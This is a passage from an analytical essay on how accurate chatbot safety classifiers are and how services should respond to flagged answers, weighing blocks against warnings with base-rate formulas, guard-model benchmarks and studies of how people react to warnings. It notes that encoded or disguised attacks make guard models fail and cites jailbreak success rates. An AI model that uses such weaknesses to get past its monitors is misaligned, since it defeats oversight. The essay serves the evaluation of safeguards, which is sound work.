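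The researchers would then adjust the classifier's threshold in each version until the red-teamers succeeded equally often, and compare how many legitimate requests each version flagged. If the silent version flagged 0.03% of them and the visible version 0.3%, silence would prevent 27 mistaken flags per 10,000 legitimate requests. The researchers would weigh that benefit against how often the professionals relied on a weakened answer without noticing, and how many mistaken flags users of the visible version got corrected. If both versions flagged about the same number of legitimate requests, the main argument for silence would fail.

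The professionals would have to agree beforehand to receive some weakened answers. That would probably make them more suspicious than ordinary users, so the test would underestimate how often people rely on such answers.

A third group could receive each notice a day late. The delay would slow an attacker's trial and error, and most honest users could still go back and check their work. If the nursing student's exam was that afternoon, though, she would get the notice too late.

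## How likely a flagged answer is to be harmful, and how likely it must be to justify a block

The case for blocking, warning or replacing depends on how often flagged answers are harmful. Blocking seldom denies an honest user an answer if nine flags in ten are right, but if only one in ten is right, most blocks affect people like the nursing student. A service also has to decide how likely harm must be before it acts, which depends on how bad the harm would be and how much each response burdens the user.

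### The chance that a flag is right

Five quantities determine how often a flag on an answer is right.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example value |
|---|---|---|
| π | Base rate, the share of requests that are harmful | 0.001 |
| m | Share of harmful requests that the generator answers | 0.05 or 0.5 |
| a | Share of harmless requests that the generator answers | 0.99 |
| r | Catch rate, the share of harmful answers that the classifier flags | 0.9 |
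| f | False positive rate, the share of harmless answers that it flags | 0.0005 |

A correct flag needs a harmful request, an answer from the generator and a flag from the classifier. The share of all requests that end this way is πmr. For a false alarm, the request is harmless, the generator answers it and the classifier flags the answer anyway, which gives (1 − π)af. The chance that a flag is right is the first share divided by the sum of the two:

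chance = πmr / (πmr + (1 − π)af)

The values are illustrative, although the false positive rate matches the 0.05% of production traffic that Anthropic's latest weapons classifier refuses. In this example, 1,000 of every million requests are harmful, and the result depends heavily on how many of those the generator answers.

| | Weak refusal training (m = 0.5) | Strong refusal training (m = 0.05) |
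|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 500 | 50 |
| Correct flags | 450 | 45 |
| Harmful answers missed | 50 | 5 |
| False alarms | about 495 | about 495 |
| Chance that a flag is right | 48% | 8% |

Better refusal training makes the service safer by cutting the number of harmful answers that get past both systems from 50 to 5. But it doesn't reduce false alarms, so a flagged answer is less likely to be harmful. If the service blocks every flagged answer, the number of wrongful blocks for each correct one rises from about one to eleven.

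The formula is easier to read in odds, meaning the chance that a flag is right divided by the chance that it is wrong:

odds = π/(1 − π) × m/a × r/f

With strong refusal training, the odds that a flagged answer is harmful are about 1/999 × 1/20 × 1,800, or 1 to 11. The middle term measures how strongly the generator's willingness to answer suggests that the answer is harmless. It cuts the odds to a twentieth on ordinary traffic but barely changes them under attack. If every harmful request were a jailbreak that worked 86% of the time, as in the tests of Anthropic's first classifiers, the middle term would be about 0.87 and a flag would have a 61% chance of being right.

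The usual version of the formula omits the middle term. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of systems that monitor language models, uses this version to adjust results to a realistic base rate. This works if π is the share of harmful cases in what the monitor sees. Using the share of harmful *requests* instead would give 64% in this example, nearly eight times the true figure for the well-trained generator. OpenAI's forecast for GPT-5.6 Sol avoids the problem because it predicts the rate of harmful outputs, which is πm. At 8.6 harassing turns per 100,000, with the other example values unchanged, about 14% of flags would be correct.

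For at least half of a classifier's flags to be right, r/f must be at least as large as the odds against an answer being harmful before it is flagged, where r is the share of harmful answers the classifier flags and f is the share of harmless answers it flags. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) derives this limit for tools that predict violent reoffending, and notes that it also applies to neural networks and human judgement. With strong refusal training, about one answer in 19,800 is harmful. A classifier that catches 90% of harmful answers would then have to flag fewer than one harmless answer in 22,000 for most of its flags to be right.

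### Finding the base rate

Companies can't simply read the base rate off the number of flags. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined an AI judge that checked agents handling customers' transactions. On one set of conversations the judge reported no defects, while human reviewers confirmed 23. There is a standard correction for a judge's errors:

true share = (flag rate − f) / (r − f)

This method can't estimate how many answers are harmful when the flag rate is zero, and when harm is rare, a small error in the false-alarm rate, f, can badly distort the estimate. In the example with strong refusal training, the classifier flags 0.0545% of answers, and nearly all of those flags are false alarms. If the company thought f was 0.04% when it was really 0.05%, it would estimate three times too many harmful answers. If it thought f was 0.06%, its estimate would be below zero. *Evaluating Deception,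 Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) therefore recommends that researchers report how often flags are right across a plausible range of base rates.

The base rate also differs between conversations. Suppose earlier messages raise the chance of a harmful request from one in a thousand to one in ten. With strong refusal training and the same classifier, the chance that a flagged answer is harmful rises from 8% to 91%. The same text with the same score can therefore justify different responses in different conversations.

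### Where independence fails

The formula is exact if the company measures r and f on its own generator's answers. Often it has only figures from a benchmark (a standard set of test examples) that uses other models' answers. Using those figures assumes that the classifier's errors are independent of the generator's decisions to answer.

It is doubtful that either of the classifier's error rates stays the same when the generator is well trained. Harmful requests that get past such a generator tend to be subtle or disguised, and the classifier may miss the answers for the same reason. If its catch rate r on them is 50% instead of 90%, the chance that a flag is right falls from 8% to 5%. The generator also declines some harmless requests that look suspicious, so the classifier never sees the answers most likely to cause false alarms. If that halves the false-alarm rate f, the chance rises from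 8% to 15%. Only the ratio r/f affects this chance, so it would stay at 8% if both rates fell by half, though the classifier would miss many more harmful answers.

Studies outside safety suggest that AI systems share mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with a different kind of AI judge on grading tasks. The language models repeated nearly all of the other judge's confident errors, and the errors stayed correlated when the researchers switched to each vendor's more capable model. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions. These correlations probably overstate how much the models share mistakes, because each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and a surprising outcome makes even independent forecasters wrong in the same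 direction.

A classifier built from the same kind of language model as the generator, and trained on similar data, is less likely to catch what the generator missed. Designing two systems differently can reduce the overlap in what they miss, as it did for Anthropic's probe and separate classifier.

The simple formula also assumes that an answer to a harmful request is harmful. Some of these answers are only the cautions that Li and Zhan describe, and they should be left out of m. A flag on a caution is a false positive, even though the request was harmful.

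### Measured error rates

Researchers often call a safety classifier built from a language model a guard model. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 18 of them in *TRACE*. Four small open models responded to 1,993 prompts in English and Chinese, some from a collection of harmful requests and attacks and some from real conversations. Developers had removed the tendency to refuse from two of these four models. Three larger models labelled each response safe or unsafe by majority vote, and people checked cases where the models couldn't quote evidence.

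The average F1 score on final answers was 70.5, compared with 75.8 on the prompts. Companies that publish only a classifier's results on prompts may therefore give too favourable a picture of how it handles answers. The guard models also failed in different directions:

| Guard model | F1 on final answers | More common error |
|---|---|---|
| YuFeng-XGuard 8B (Alibaba) | 86.1 | Fairly balanced |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B (OpenAI) | 81.4 | Missing harmful answers |
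| Llama Guard 4 12B (Meta) | 62.9 | Missing harmful answers |
| ShieldGemma 9B (Google) | 57.9 | Flagging harmless answers |
| Llama Guard 1 7B (Meta) | 34.7 | Missing harmful answers |

YuFeng-XGuard, the best of the classifiers tested, missed 10.6% of harmful answers and flagged 14.8% of harmless ones. About 83% of its flags were correct, partly because 45% of the answers in the test were harmful. In the example with a million requests and strong refusal training, where harmful answers are much rarer, the same error rates would produce about 45 correct flags and 146,000 false alarms, so about one flag in 3,300 would be correct.

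No company could run a service like that, but real traffic would probably produce fewer false alarms. Some of the harmless answers in *TRACE* were responses to harmful prompts, and such answers are easier to mistake for harmful text than a recipe or a spreadsheet formula is. A company can also reduce false alarms by raising the threshold. Still, some of the mistakes would occur in ordinary use. For example, OpenAI's guard model flagged a general overview of investment products as unqualified financial advice.

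Attacks that disguise a request by encoding it make all 18 guard models perform worse. On final answers to such requests, YuFeng-XGuard's F1 score fell to 35, and no model scored above 43. When the generator can decode a request that the classifier can't, m stays high while r falls sharply, which is the worst case for the independence assumption.

*Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) describes a prompt classifier that wrongly flagged, on average, fewer than 1.5% of prompts across seven ordinary test sets. One version flagged none of the school mathematics problems but 5.3% of a set of everyday instructions. A single figure for the false-alarm rate f therefore hides large differences between users, and a service for programmers could have far fewer false alarms than a general chatbot with the same classifier.

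Evidence from medicine is closer to the nursing student's case. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) tested classifiers on 1,100 high-risk medical queries and 1,000 harmless clinical questions.

| Classifier | Harmful queries caught | Harmless questions flagged | r/f |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 98.6% | 7.4% | 13 |
| OpenAI's moderation model | 46.0% | 0.2% | 230 |

A flag from OpenAI's model multiplies the odds of harm by 230, and a flag from Llama Guard by only 13. OpenAI's model therefore gives much better grounds for a block, although Llama Guard looks much better to someone who wants to stop harmful queries. The comparison is rough, because the 0.2% false-positive rate for OpenAI's model comes from just two flagged questions, and the true rate could plausibly be between 0.02% and 0.7%. The test also covers only questions, not answers.

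Measuring such low rates requires large samples. To show with 95% confidence that a classifier flags fewer than 0.05% of harmless answers, a tester would need to run it on about 6,000 harmless answers and get no flags.

**How r and f change in use.** A classifier trained on one source of data may do worse on another. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) reports that a prompt classifier had an F1 score of 88.9 on the dataset it was trained for and 69.3 on a set of toxic chats.

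Harmless background material can also change a verdict. Chatbots often retrieve documents and add them to the user's question before answering. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested how this affects five classifiers, using about 54,000 responses that eight models gave to harmful requests. Each classifier judged every response twice, once with the plain request and once with five Wikipedia extracts added to the request. The verdict changed in 8.4% of cases on average. Of 150 changes that the researchers labelled by hand, 64% went from right to wrong. Adding just one document caused most of the effect.

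*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) describes a classifier that checks a streamed answer after every sentence and stops it at the first flag. This gives a harmless answer many chances to trigger a flag. If each check had an independent 0.05% chance of a false alarm, a harmless answer of 20 sentences would have about a 1% chance of being stopped by mistake. Checks of the same answer are correlated, so the real figure would be lower, but a company needs to measure f per answer rather than per check.

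### When two judges disagree

All these error rates depend on someone's labels. In *Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment*, Shen, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to resist jailbreaks and used Llama Guard to judge the results. They checked those judgements by giving the same 400 answers to a judge based on a DeepSeek model.

| | Second judge: unsafe | Second judge: safe |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard: unsafe | 36 | 26 |
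| Llama Guard: safe | 13 | 325 |

Llama Guard and the second judge agreed on 90% of the answers. Most of the answers were clearly safe, so two judges labelling at random, at the same rates, would have agreed on 76%. For a service deciding whether to block, the flagged answers are the ones that matter, and the second judge didn't confirm 26 of Llama Guard's 62 flags (42%).

Either judge can be wrong, so this doesn't prove that 42% of the flags were wrong. The second judge seems to have a stricter standard for calling an answer unsafe. Shen and colleagues also looked at 252 flagged answers from the model before its safety training, when Llama Guard flagged about 80% of all answers. The second judge confirmed only about 58–60% of those 252. If the disagreements had been random errors, the share confirmed should have risen when more of the answers were harmful. It stayed about the same, and the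 researchers' own reading of the answers also pointed to a stricter standard.

Human labels don't settle whether an answer is harmful either. *PreAct-Bench* reports that annotators' agreement on how unethical a model's behaviour was averaged 0.47, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Some apparent false positives are therefore disagreements about policy, which a more accurate classifier can't remove.

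Shen and colleagues' comparison used only harmful requests, so it doesn't measure how often flags would be confirmed in real traffic, where most requests are harmless. The share of unconfirmed flags would probably be higher there.

### How much of the refusing the classifier does

A company that reports that its whole service refuses nearly all harmful requests has given only weak evidence that its classifier works, because the generator may have made many of those refusals. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) show this in *0%, 45%, or 99%*. They put a classifier in front of a generator, so that either could refuse. The classifier's blocks always used the same fixed message, so the researchers could count them separately from the generator's refusals.

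| What the classifier read | Its share of all refusals |
|---|---|
| A placeholder, because the harmful request was in an image that it couldn't read | 0% |
| The disguised request, as the attacker sent it | 41–45% |
| The undisguised request, which a real service wouldn't have | 99% |

In one of the middle cases, the classifier blocked 28 of 100 requests and the generator refused another 34. Counting only the total number of refusals would have attributed all 62 to the classifier.

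In the study, the classifier blocked 28–30% of disguised requests, but 98% when the researchers gave it the plain text. A benchmark that supplies the plain text will therefore overestimate the catch rate, r.

But these classifiers read requests before the generator answered, and Zhang and colleagues say their design can't evaluate a classifier that reads answers. The 41–45% is also a share of refusals, which could be large because the classifier blocks many harmless requests, so it can't be used as r or as the chance that a flag is right. When a classifier reads answers, the generator has already had a chance to refuse, so the company can count the blocks as the classifier's own contribution and have people review a sample of them.

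### Can the score supply the probability?

If a classifier's score were an accurate probability, the service could read the chance of harm directly from it and wouldn't need the formula. But *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) tested nine guard models on 12 benchmarks and found that they tended to be overconfident, particularly under jailbreak attacks.

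Newer models still have this problem. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) found an average gap between confidence and accuracy of about 14 percentage points for Qwen3Guard and 9 for its own model. It also found that moving the phrase "credit card details" within a prompt could reverse a guard model's verdict. Adding a second model to check the first doesn't solve this. *CorrectGuard* (2026) tested models that estimate whether a classifier's verdict is correct, and the best was off by about 21 points on average on unfamiliar datasets.

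Even a perfectly calibrated score can mislead if harm is much rarer in use than in testing. Lek and colleagues' model scores text by the difference between how well it fits the label "unsafe" and how well it fits "safe". To convert this score into a probability, they assume that safe and unsafe text are equally common. A probability of 90% then means odds of 9 to 1 that the text is unsafe. If only one answer in 19,800 is harmful, the same evidence gives odds of about 1 to 2,200, or a probability of 0.05%. A service can make this adjustment only if it knows the base rate.

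### The cost of each response

Even if a service knows the chance that a flagged answer is harmful, whether to block it depends on how bad each mistake would be. Let H be how bad it is to show a harmful answer, B how bad it is to block a harmless one, and w how bad it is to put a warning on a harmless one. A warning on a harmful answer prevents a share e of the harm.

| Response | Cost if the answer is harmful | Cost if it is harmless |
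|---|---|---|
| Show | H | 0 |
| Warn | (1 − e)H | w |
| Block | 0 | B |

The service should choose the response with the lowest expected cost. In terms of the odds of harm, a warning is better than showing the answer plainly when odds × eH is greater than w, meaning that the harm it prevents outweighs the nuisance. It is better than a block when odds × (1 − e)H is less than B − w, meaning that the harm it lets through is smaller than the value it preserves. A warning is therefore best when the odds of harm are between

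w / (eH) and (B − w) / ((1 − e)H)

This range exists only if w/B is less than e. For example, a warning that burdens a harmless reader a tenth as much as a block does must prevent more than a tenth of the harm. If there is no such range, the service should show the answer when the odds of harm are below B/H and block it when they are above.

With B = 1, w = 0.1 and e = 0.4, the right response depends on how serious the harm is:

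| Cost of harm (H) | Warn if the chance of harm is between | A flag with an 8% chance | A flag with a 48% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% and 60% | Show | Warn |
| 5 | 5% and 23% | Warn | Block |
| 100 | 0.25% and 1.5% | Block | Block |

A block can be right even when the flag is probably wrong. If a harmful answer is 100 times as bad as a wrongful block, an 8% chance of harm is more than enough to justify a block. This supports Anthropic's wide blocks around biology, but an offensive joke might be no worse than a wrongful block.

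If e is 0, a warning is never best, because it adds a nuisance and prevents no harm. But blocking isn't always the best alternative. For the 8% flag with H = 5, a warning is worthwhile only if it prevents at least 22% of the harm. Below that, the service should show the answer without a warning, since blocking would be even worse. Critics of warnings who conclude that services should block instead need a separate argument about H or B. The values of e and B have to come from studies of how people respond to warnings and of what they lose when a service withholds harmless answers.

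The same calculation works for a replacement answer, with e as the share of harm it removes and w as the share of usefulness it loses. With H = 5, a replacement that removes 90% of the harm and loses 30% of the usefulness would be slightly better than the warning for the 8% flag and better than a block for the 48% flag. With H = 100, a block would still be best for both flags.

### What the rule assumes

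H, B, w and e vary with the reader, but the rule uses a fixed value for each. Averaging e across attackers and people in distress could lead a service to warn about material that is dangerous only when an attacker uses it. The rule also treats each warning separately, although a needless warning may lower e for later ones.

It also assumes that a block prevents all the harm, so H should include only the harm that the answer adds to what other sources already make possible. For the nursing student, B may be small on most days but large on the afternoon of an exam.

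Comparing the harm of blocking a harmless answer with the harm of showing a harmful one requires moral judgement as well as estimation. Two companies could agree on every error rate and still choose different responses because they disagree about how much weight to give the people who lose harmless answers relative to the people whom blocks protect.

### Chow's reject option

The rule resembles an older idea in the theory of classification, the reject option, which lets a classifier decline to choose a label when it is too uncertain. *Precision and Recall Reject Curves for Classification* (2023) credits C. K. Chow with introducing the idea and the best trade-off between errors and rejections. Chow's first paper on the subject, which *Robust Hypothesis Testing with Abstention* (2025) cites, appeared in 1957 and dealt with machines that recognise characters.

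*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) assigns a penalty of 1 to a mistake and a penalty of c, which is less than 0.5, to a rejection. The classifier should reject when its chance of being right is no more than 1 − c. With two labels, it rejects when the probability of harm is between c and 1 − c. The rule for warnings gives the same range if H and B are both 1 and a warning has a penalty of c whether or not the answer is harmful. H and B need separate values because showing bomb instructions is a worse mistake than withholding a recipe.

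The cases Chow's rule rejects typically go to someone better able to judge. *UniGuard* (2026) tests this arrangement for safety classifiers. The classifier decides automatically when its confidence is high and otherwise passes the case to a person or a stronger model. The time and money spent on each review matter, because a classifier can look accurate by deciding only the easy cases and sending the rest to review. A warning instead leaves the decision to the reader, who may have information the classifier lacks but may also mean harm.

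Chow's rule is best only if the probabilities are correct. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites research showing that the rule performs poorly when the probabilities are badly wrong, and that separate thresholds for different classes can help. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a version in which the penalty for rejection varies from case to case. A chatbot company could use both ideas by setting separate ranges for weapons, self-harm and offensive language, and by estimating the base rate and error rates for each from its own traffic.

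## Whether warnings change what people do

A warning prevents harm only if some people act differently because of it. The number who do determines e, the share of harm that a warning prevents. Researchers have measured the effects of warnings on websites, apps, social media posts and videos, and their estimates range from almost zero to very large. The effect seems to depend largely on whether the warning interrupts people and what else they can easily do.

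### Browser warnings

Browser makers had to choose between warning users and blocking them long before chatbot makers did. If an attack is certain, the browser shows an error page that the user can't get past. If the alarm might be false, it shows a warning page that discourages the user from continuing but allows it. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) measured how often people continue, using data on 25.4 million warnings from Firefox and Chrome users who had agreed to share it.

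| Reason for the warning | Clicked through in Firefox | Clicked through in Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| The site may infect the computer (malware) | 7% | 23% |
| The site may be a fake that steals passwords (phishing) | 9% | 18% |
| The browser can't confirm the site's identity (SSL) | 33% | 70% |

All these users were already trying to open the page, so the malware and phishing warnings probably stopped most of them. Those warnings were also nearly always right. SSL warnings often appear because a site's owner has misconfigured it, and the browser usually can't tell this from an attack, so people may have learned that it is often safe to ignore SSL warnings.

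That can't be the whole explanation, because Chrome's users clicked through SSL warnings twice as often as Firefox's. Part of the gap comes from how often each browser repeats a warning. Suppose a user turns back from one suspicious site and visits another nine times. Firefox can remember the exception and warn only once about each site, so the click-through rate is 50%. Chrome warned on every visit, so the rate is 90%. Chrome also made 20% of its SSL warnings impossible to bypass, compared with 1% in Firefox, including warnings on sites such as PayPal where people might have been most careful. Akhawe and Felt estimate that this difference could account for up to 15 points of the 37-point gap. Design probably matters too, since more people made the safe choice after Google redesigned Chrome's SSL warning to steer them towards it.

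People can ignore a warning because they trust the site. In Chrome, the click-through rate for malware warnings varied between 11% and 25% from week to week. Akhawe and Felt suggest that this happens because well-known sites sometimes load an advertisement from a malicious source, and visitors who trust the site don't believe the warning. People who rely on a chatbot might also disbelieve a notice on its answers.

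When harmful answers are rare, most flags on a chatbot's answers can be false alarms. Notices on flagged answers are then more like SSL warnings, which are also often false alarms, than malware warnings. A company that shows notices for every flag should expect many users to dismiss them.

### Habituation

People respond less to a warning they have seen many times, an effect psychologists call habituation. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues followed 102 students for three weeks. Each weekday the students chose, installed and ranked three phone apps from an app store the researchers had built. Before each installation, a warning listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers had told the students to reject any app that requested one of four risky permissions, such as deleting their photos, and said they might lose course credit if they reviewed too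 many such apps.

At the start, the students rejected 87% of the risky apps. By the end, those who always saw the same warning design rejected only 55%, while those whose warnings kept changing in appearance, with some animated, still rejected 76%. The students saw about five warnings a day, and 63% of the warnings listed only harmless permissions, so they had a lot of practice clicking past them.

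People can start to habituate to warnings very early. *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, by Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, reports brain scans showing a sharp drop in visual processing the second time people saw a warning. Vance and colleagues found that attention partly recovered after a day without warnings, but not enough to offset the overall decline.

However, a warning can keep some of its effect even after people have seen it many times. Garcia-Pueyo, Guthrie and colleagues (2022), in *Informative Integrity Frictions in Social Networks*, describe a randomised test at Facebook, where they worked. When users tried to share a link that mentioned COVID-19, half of them first got a notice with a link to more information and buttons to continue or go back. Among people who saw the notice at least ten times, the share who cancelled fell by 25 percentage points between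 the first and tenth notices, but it levelled off at about the fifth.

Together, these results support showing few warnings and varying their design. The students in Vance and colleagues' study had clear instructions and a reason to obey them, yet after three weeks they installed almost half of the risky apps when the warning's design stayed the same. Chatbot users have no such instructions, so they might start ignoring a frequent notice even sooner.

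### Interstitial and contextual warnings

*Adapting Security Warnings to Counter Online Disinformation* (Kaiser, Wei and colleagues, 2020) compared interstitial warnings, which cover the content, with contextual warnings, which leave it visible. The researchers asked 40 students to look up four facts on Google and named two websites that could supply each one. In two of the searches, the first website carried a disinformation warning. Half the students saw a contextual warning beside the search result, and the other half saw an interstitial warning after clicking the result.

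| | Contextual | Interstitial |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked through the warning | 33 of 40 times | 18 of 40 times |
| Visited another source | 11 of 40 times | 23 of 40 times |

Of the 20 students shown the contextual warning, 13 didn't realise it was about disinformation, and some of these had noticed only the icon. All 20 students in the other group noticed the interstitial warning, but 7 of them thought it was about a virus or another threat and quickly went back without reading it. Kaiser and colleagues cite a similar result from security research, in which 79% of people turned back at interstitial warnings and 13% at contextual ones.

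The researchers then tested eight interstitial warnings on 238 paid online workers, using a simulated search engine. Participants looked at a second source in 86% of searches with a warning, compared with 19% of searches without one.

This second experiment tested why interstitials work. Some of the warnings explained what disinformation is and why it matters. Others used a red background and threatening words, and one said only that the website was dangerous. Participants then answered questions about what the warning meant and whether they feared harm. Among liberal participants, 87% went to another source after seeing the warning that people understood best, compared with 85% for the one they understood worst. The most and least frightening warnings also had similar effects, and the results were much the same among conservatives. Some of these groups were small, one with only 17 observations,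 so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit from a clearer explanation.

Kaiser and colleagues suspect that much of the effect came from friction, the extra effort of reading the warning and clicking past it. Turning back was easy because other search results contained the same fact.

If interstitials deter people mainly by being inconvenient, the case for showing a flagged answer with a warning is weaker, because that case depends on readers making an informed choice. Such an interstitial is more like a weak block, and it will also turn away people with good reasons to read the answer.

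Facebook's notice raises the same doubt. It contained little more than a statement that the post mentioned COVID-19, yet people cancelled 46% of the shares it interrupted. They pressed "Go back" in only 4.5% of cases and clicked outside the notice in the rest. The notice appeared on both accurate and false links, and the cancellation rate doesn't show how many of the abandoned links were accurate.

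### Labels on social media posts

Kaiser and colleagues also review earlier experiments on fact-check labels, which had mixed results. Some found no significant effect on what people believed. In one, labels made stories seem less accurate at first, but not when people saw the same stories again later. Facebook stopped using its "disputed" labels after its own research found them of limited use. Most of these experiments showed people screenshots and asked what they would do, which is weaker evidence than observing what they actually do.

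More recent experiments have found clearer effects. Social Media Lab's *[New Paper Alert] To Share or Not to Share* summarises a randomised study by Gruzd, Mai and Soares (2024), who showed 1,500 people false claims about the war in Ukraine on an imitation of Facebook. People who saw no warnings interacted with the false posts 0.9 times on average, compared with 0.62 times for those who saw a fact-checking footnote under the post and 0.60 times for those who saw a blur filter over the image or video. Both warnings cut interactions by about a third, and the difference between them was not significant.

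This seems to contradict Kaiser and colleagues, whose interstitials did much better than contextual warnings, but the two experiments measured different things. People about to comment on or share a post have usually looked at it long enough to see a footnote, while people scanning search results may never see a small icon. A notice under a chatbot's answer might therefore make people more careful about passing the answer on without making them less likely to read it.

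**Who gives the warning.** *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?* (Horne, 2024) showed eight posts, half of them false, to each of 2,049 Facebook and Twitter users. One group saw no labels, and the others saw the false posts labeled by the platform, other users, fact-checkers or an AI tool. All four kinds of label reduced trust in the false posts, and the AI labels reduced it slightly more than the rest. All except the labels from other users also made people less willing to share the posts.

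The AI labels worked better than other labels only among people who distrusted news organisations. Earlier experiments differ on whose labels work best, and in one of them fact-checkers' labels did more than AI labels to discourage people from sharing false stories. Horne also cites Martel and Rand, who argue that researchers still need to establish in which settings labels help.

In Horne's experiment, only false posts had labels, so participants never saw the AI tool make a mistake, but users of a real classifier would. The posts also came from people and news sites, whereas on a chatbot one AI system would be warning about another from the same company. Someone who trusts AI enough to believe the warning may also trust the answer.

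### Alerts before sensitive videos

For content that is upsetting or harmful to watch rather than false, the best evidence comes from two trials for Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator. In the first, reported in *Ofcom online trials*, Ratajczak, Yang and colleagues (2022) showed six videos to 2,401 adults on an imitation video-sharing site. Three of the videos were potentially harmful: misinformation about Covid vaccines, a racist fight on the London Underground and a homophobic speech. Some participants first saw an alert that covered the screen and asked whether they wanted to skip the video. Everyone could also skip a video while it was playing.

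| Alert | Odds of skipping, relative to no alert | Estimated chance of skipping |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 42% |
| The video may contain sensitive material | 1.87 | 58% |
| Other viewers had reported it as sensitive | 2.54 | 65% |
| Named the content, such as violence | 2.57 | 65% |

Each probability in the last column is the control group's odds of skipping, 0.73, multiplied by the ratio and converted from odds to a probability. Ratajczak and colleagues report higher figures for the alerts, 65% and 72%, but these match the result of converting the ratios alone and seem to leave out the control group's odds.

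All three alerts clearly worked, but the differences between them were not significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. As in Kaiser and colleagues' experiment, the interruption seems to have mattered more than the wording.

A second trial makes the size of the effect much less certain. In *Ofcom online trials*, Ratajczak, Riddle and colleagues recruited 2,801 new participants in 2023 and reused the three harmful videos and the most general alert. People skipped 65% of the harmful videos without an alert and 67% with one, which was not a significant difference. The odds ratio was 1.12, compared with 1.87 for the same alert a year earlier.

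A technical fault may have hidden part of the effect. On some devices, mostly Apple's, videos didn't start automatically, and people skipped them without seeing anything. When the researchers removed 341 such cases, the figures became 61% without an alert and 66% with one, a small but statistically significant difference. The two trials had slightly different interfaces and some different neutral videos, but neither difference clearly explains why the alert had so much less effect in the second trial.

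The alerts at least placed little burden on viewers. In the second trial, people typically took about three seconds to respond to one. They rated the alerts about 3.8 for usefulness and 2.4 for annoyance on a five-point scale.

### Withholding by default, and removal

The second Ofcom trial also tested an option between warning and blocking. Two more groups saw the same alert with a five-second countdown. If the viewer did nothing, the site played the video for one group and skipped it for the other.

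| What happened before a harmful video | Videos skipped |
|---|---|
| No alert | 65% |
| Alert, and the viewer had to choose | 67% |
| Alert, then the video played by default | 65% |
| Alert, then the site skipped it by default | 78% |

Only skipping by default clearly reduced viewing, even though everyone in that group could still watch with one click. The trials of filters on Nextdoor fit this result, since viewers there rarely switched back to seeing everything.

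A chatbot could copy this by collapsing the flagged part of an answer until the user opens it. The nursing student would open it at once because she had asked for the dose. Collapsing it by default would have more effect on someone who had asked a broader question about painkillers and didn't particularly want to know the lethal dose.

Full removal is harder to compare with a warning because the comparison depends on what people do next. A block stops everyone from reading the answer on that service, and no warning can do better than that. But in Kaiser and colleagues' experiments, most people who turned back at a warning looked for the same fact elsewhere. Someone who meets a block might do the same, and might find a source that is less cautious than the original answer.

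The study of Facebook comments that a classifier had scored comes closest to a direct comparison. But every deletion came with a warning, and the study tracked the people who wrote the comments, so it can't show how readers would respond to a warning on a comment that stayed visible.

*Public Support for Misinformation Interventions Depends On Perceived Fairness, Effectiveness, and Intrusiveness* (King, Phillips and Carley, 2026) surveyed 1,010 American social media users about ten ways of dealing with misinformation. Respondents preferred options that left users in control, such as labelling posts, to removing posts or accounts. Perceived fairness predicted their support better than perceived effectiveness did. A company that cares about its reputation might therefore choose labels, but their popularity is not evidence that they prevent harm.

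### Side effects

A warning on one item can make items without warnings seem more reliable, which is called the implied truth effect. Kaiser and colleagues cite an experiment by Pennycook and others in which labels on some false headlines led people to rate other headlines as more accurate. If a classifier misses a harmful answer, users may take the lack of a warning as a sign that the answer is safe.

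The size of the problem depends on how much the classifier misses. Suppose that it flags a share r of harmful answers, that a warning prevents a share e of the harm from each of those, and that the missing warning increases the harm from each of the others by a share t. The overall reduction in harm is:

r × e − (1 − r) × t

With e at 30% and t at 10%, a classifier that catches 90% of harmful answers reduces harm by 26%. One that catches half, as the best classifier did in the study of counselling sessions, reduces it by only 10%. If a classifier caught fewer than a quarter, its warnings would do more harm than good. These values of e and t are only examples, and t may be close to zero for users who rarely see a notice.

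A warning can also make people want to see what it covers. One student in Kaiser and colleagues' first experiment usually obeyed browser warnings, but went back and tried to reach the site after realising that this warning was about disinformation, not malware. The student disliked being told what to read.

In the Ofcom trials, which were larger, people who chose to watch a harmful video after an alert watched for longer than people who had seen no alert. In the second trial, the median was 32 to 34 seconds with an alert and 18 seconds without. Ratajczak and colleagues explain that the alert had already led many viewers who disliked such videos to skip them, while without an alert those viewers would have started watching and soon stopped. This accounts for the difference even if the alerts made nobody more curious. In the first trial, likes, shares and comments on the harmful videos all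 fell when researchers counted everyone, including the people who skipped, so if the alerts did attract some viewers, they put off more.

In the first Ofcom trial, people who saw either of the two more specific alerts were less likely to report videos to the site. Perhaps they thought the site already knew about the problem or had dealt with it. The second trial found no significant difference, but it used only the general alert, which hadn't clearly reduced reporting in the first trial either. A drop in reports would remove one advantage of warnings for a chatbot company that relies on users to find its classifier's mistakes.

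### What carries over to a chatbot

The reductions below, calculated from the figures above, show the share of unwanted behaviour that each warning prevented. This makes the experiments easier to compare.

| Warning | Unwanted behaviour | Without | With | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interstitial on a search result | Relying on the first source | 81% | 14% | 83% |
| General alert, first Ofcom trial | Watching a harmful video through | 58% | 42% | 27% |
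| General alert, second Ofcom trial | The same | 35% | 33% | 6% |
| Alert that skips by default | The same | 35% | 22% | 37% |
| Footnote on a false post | Interactions per person | 0.90 | 0.62 | 31% |
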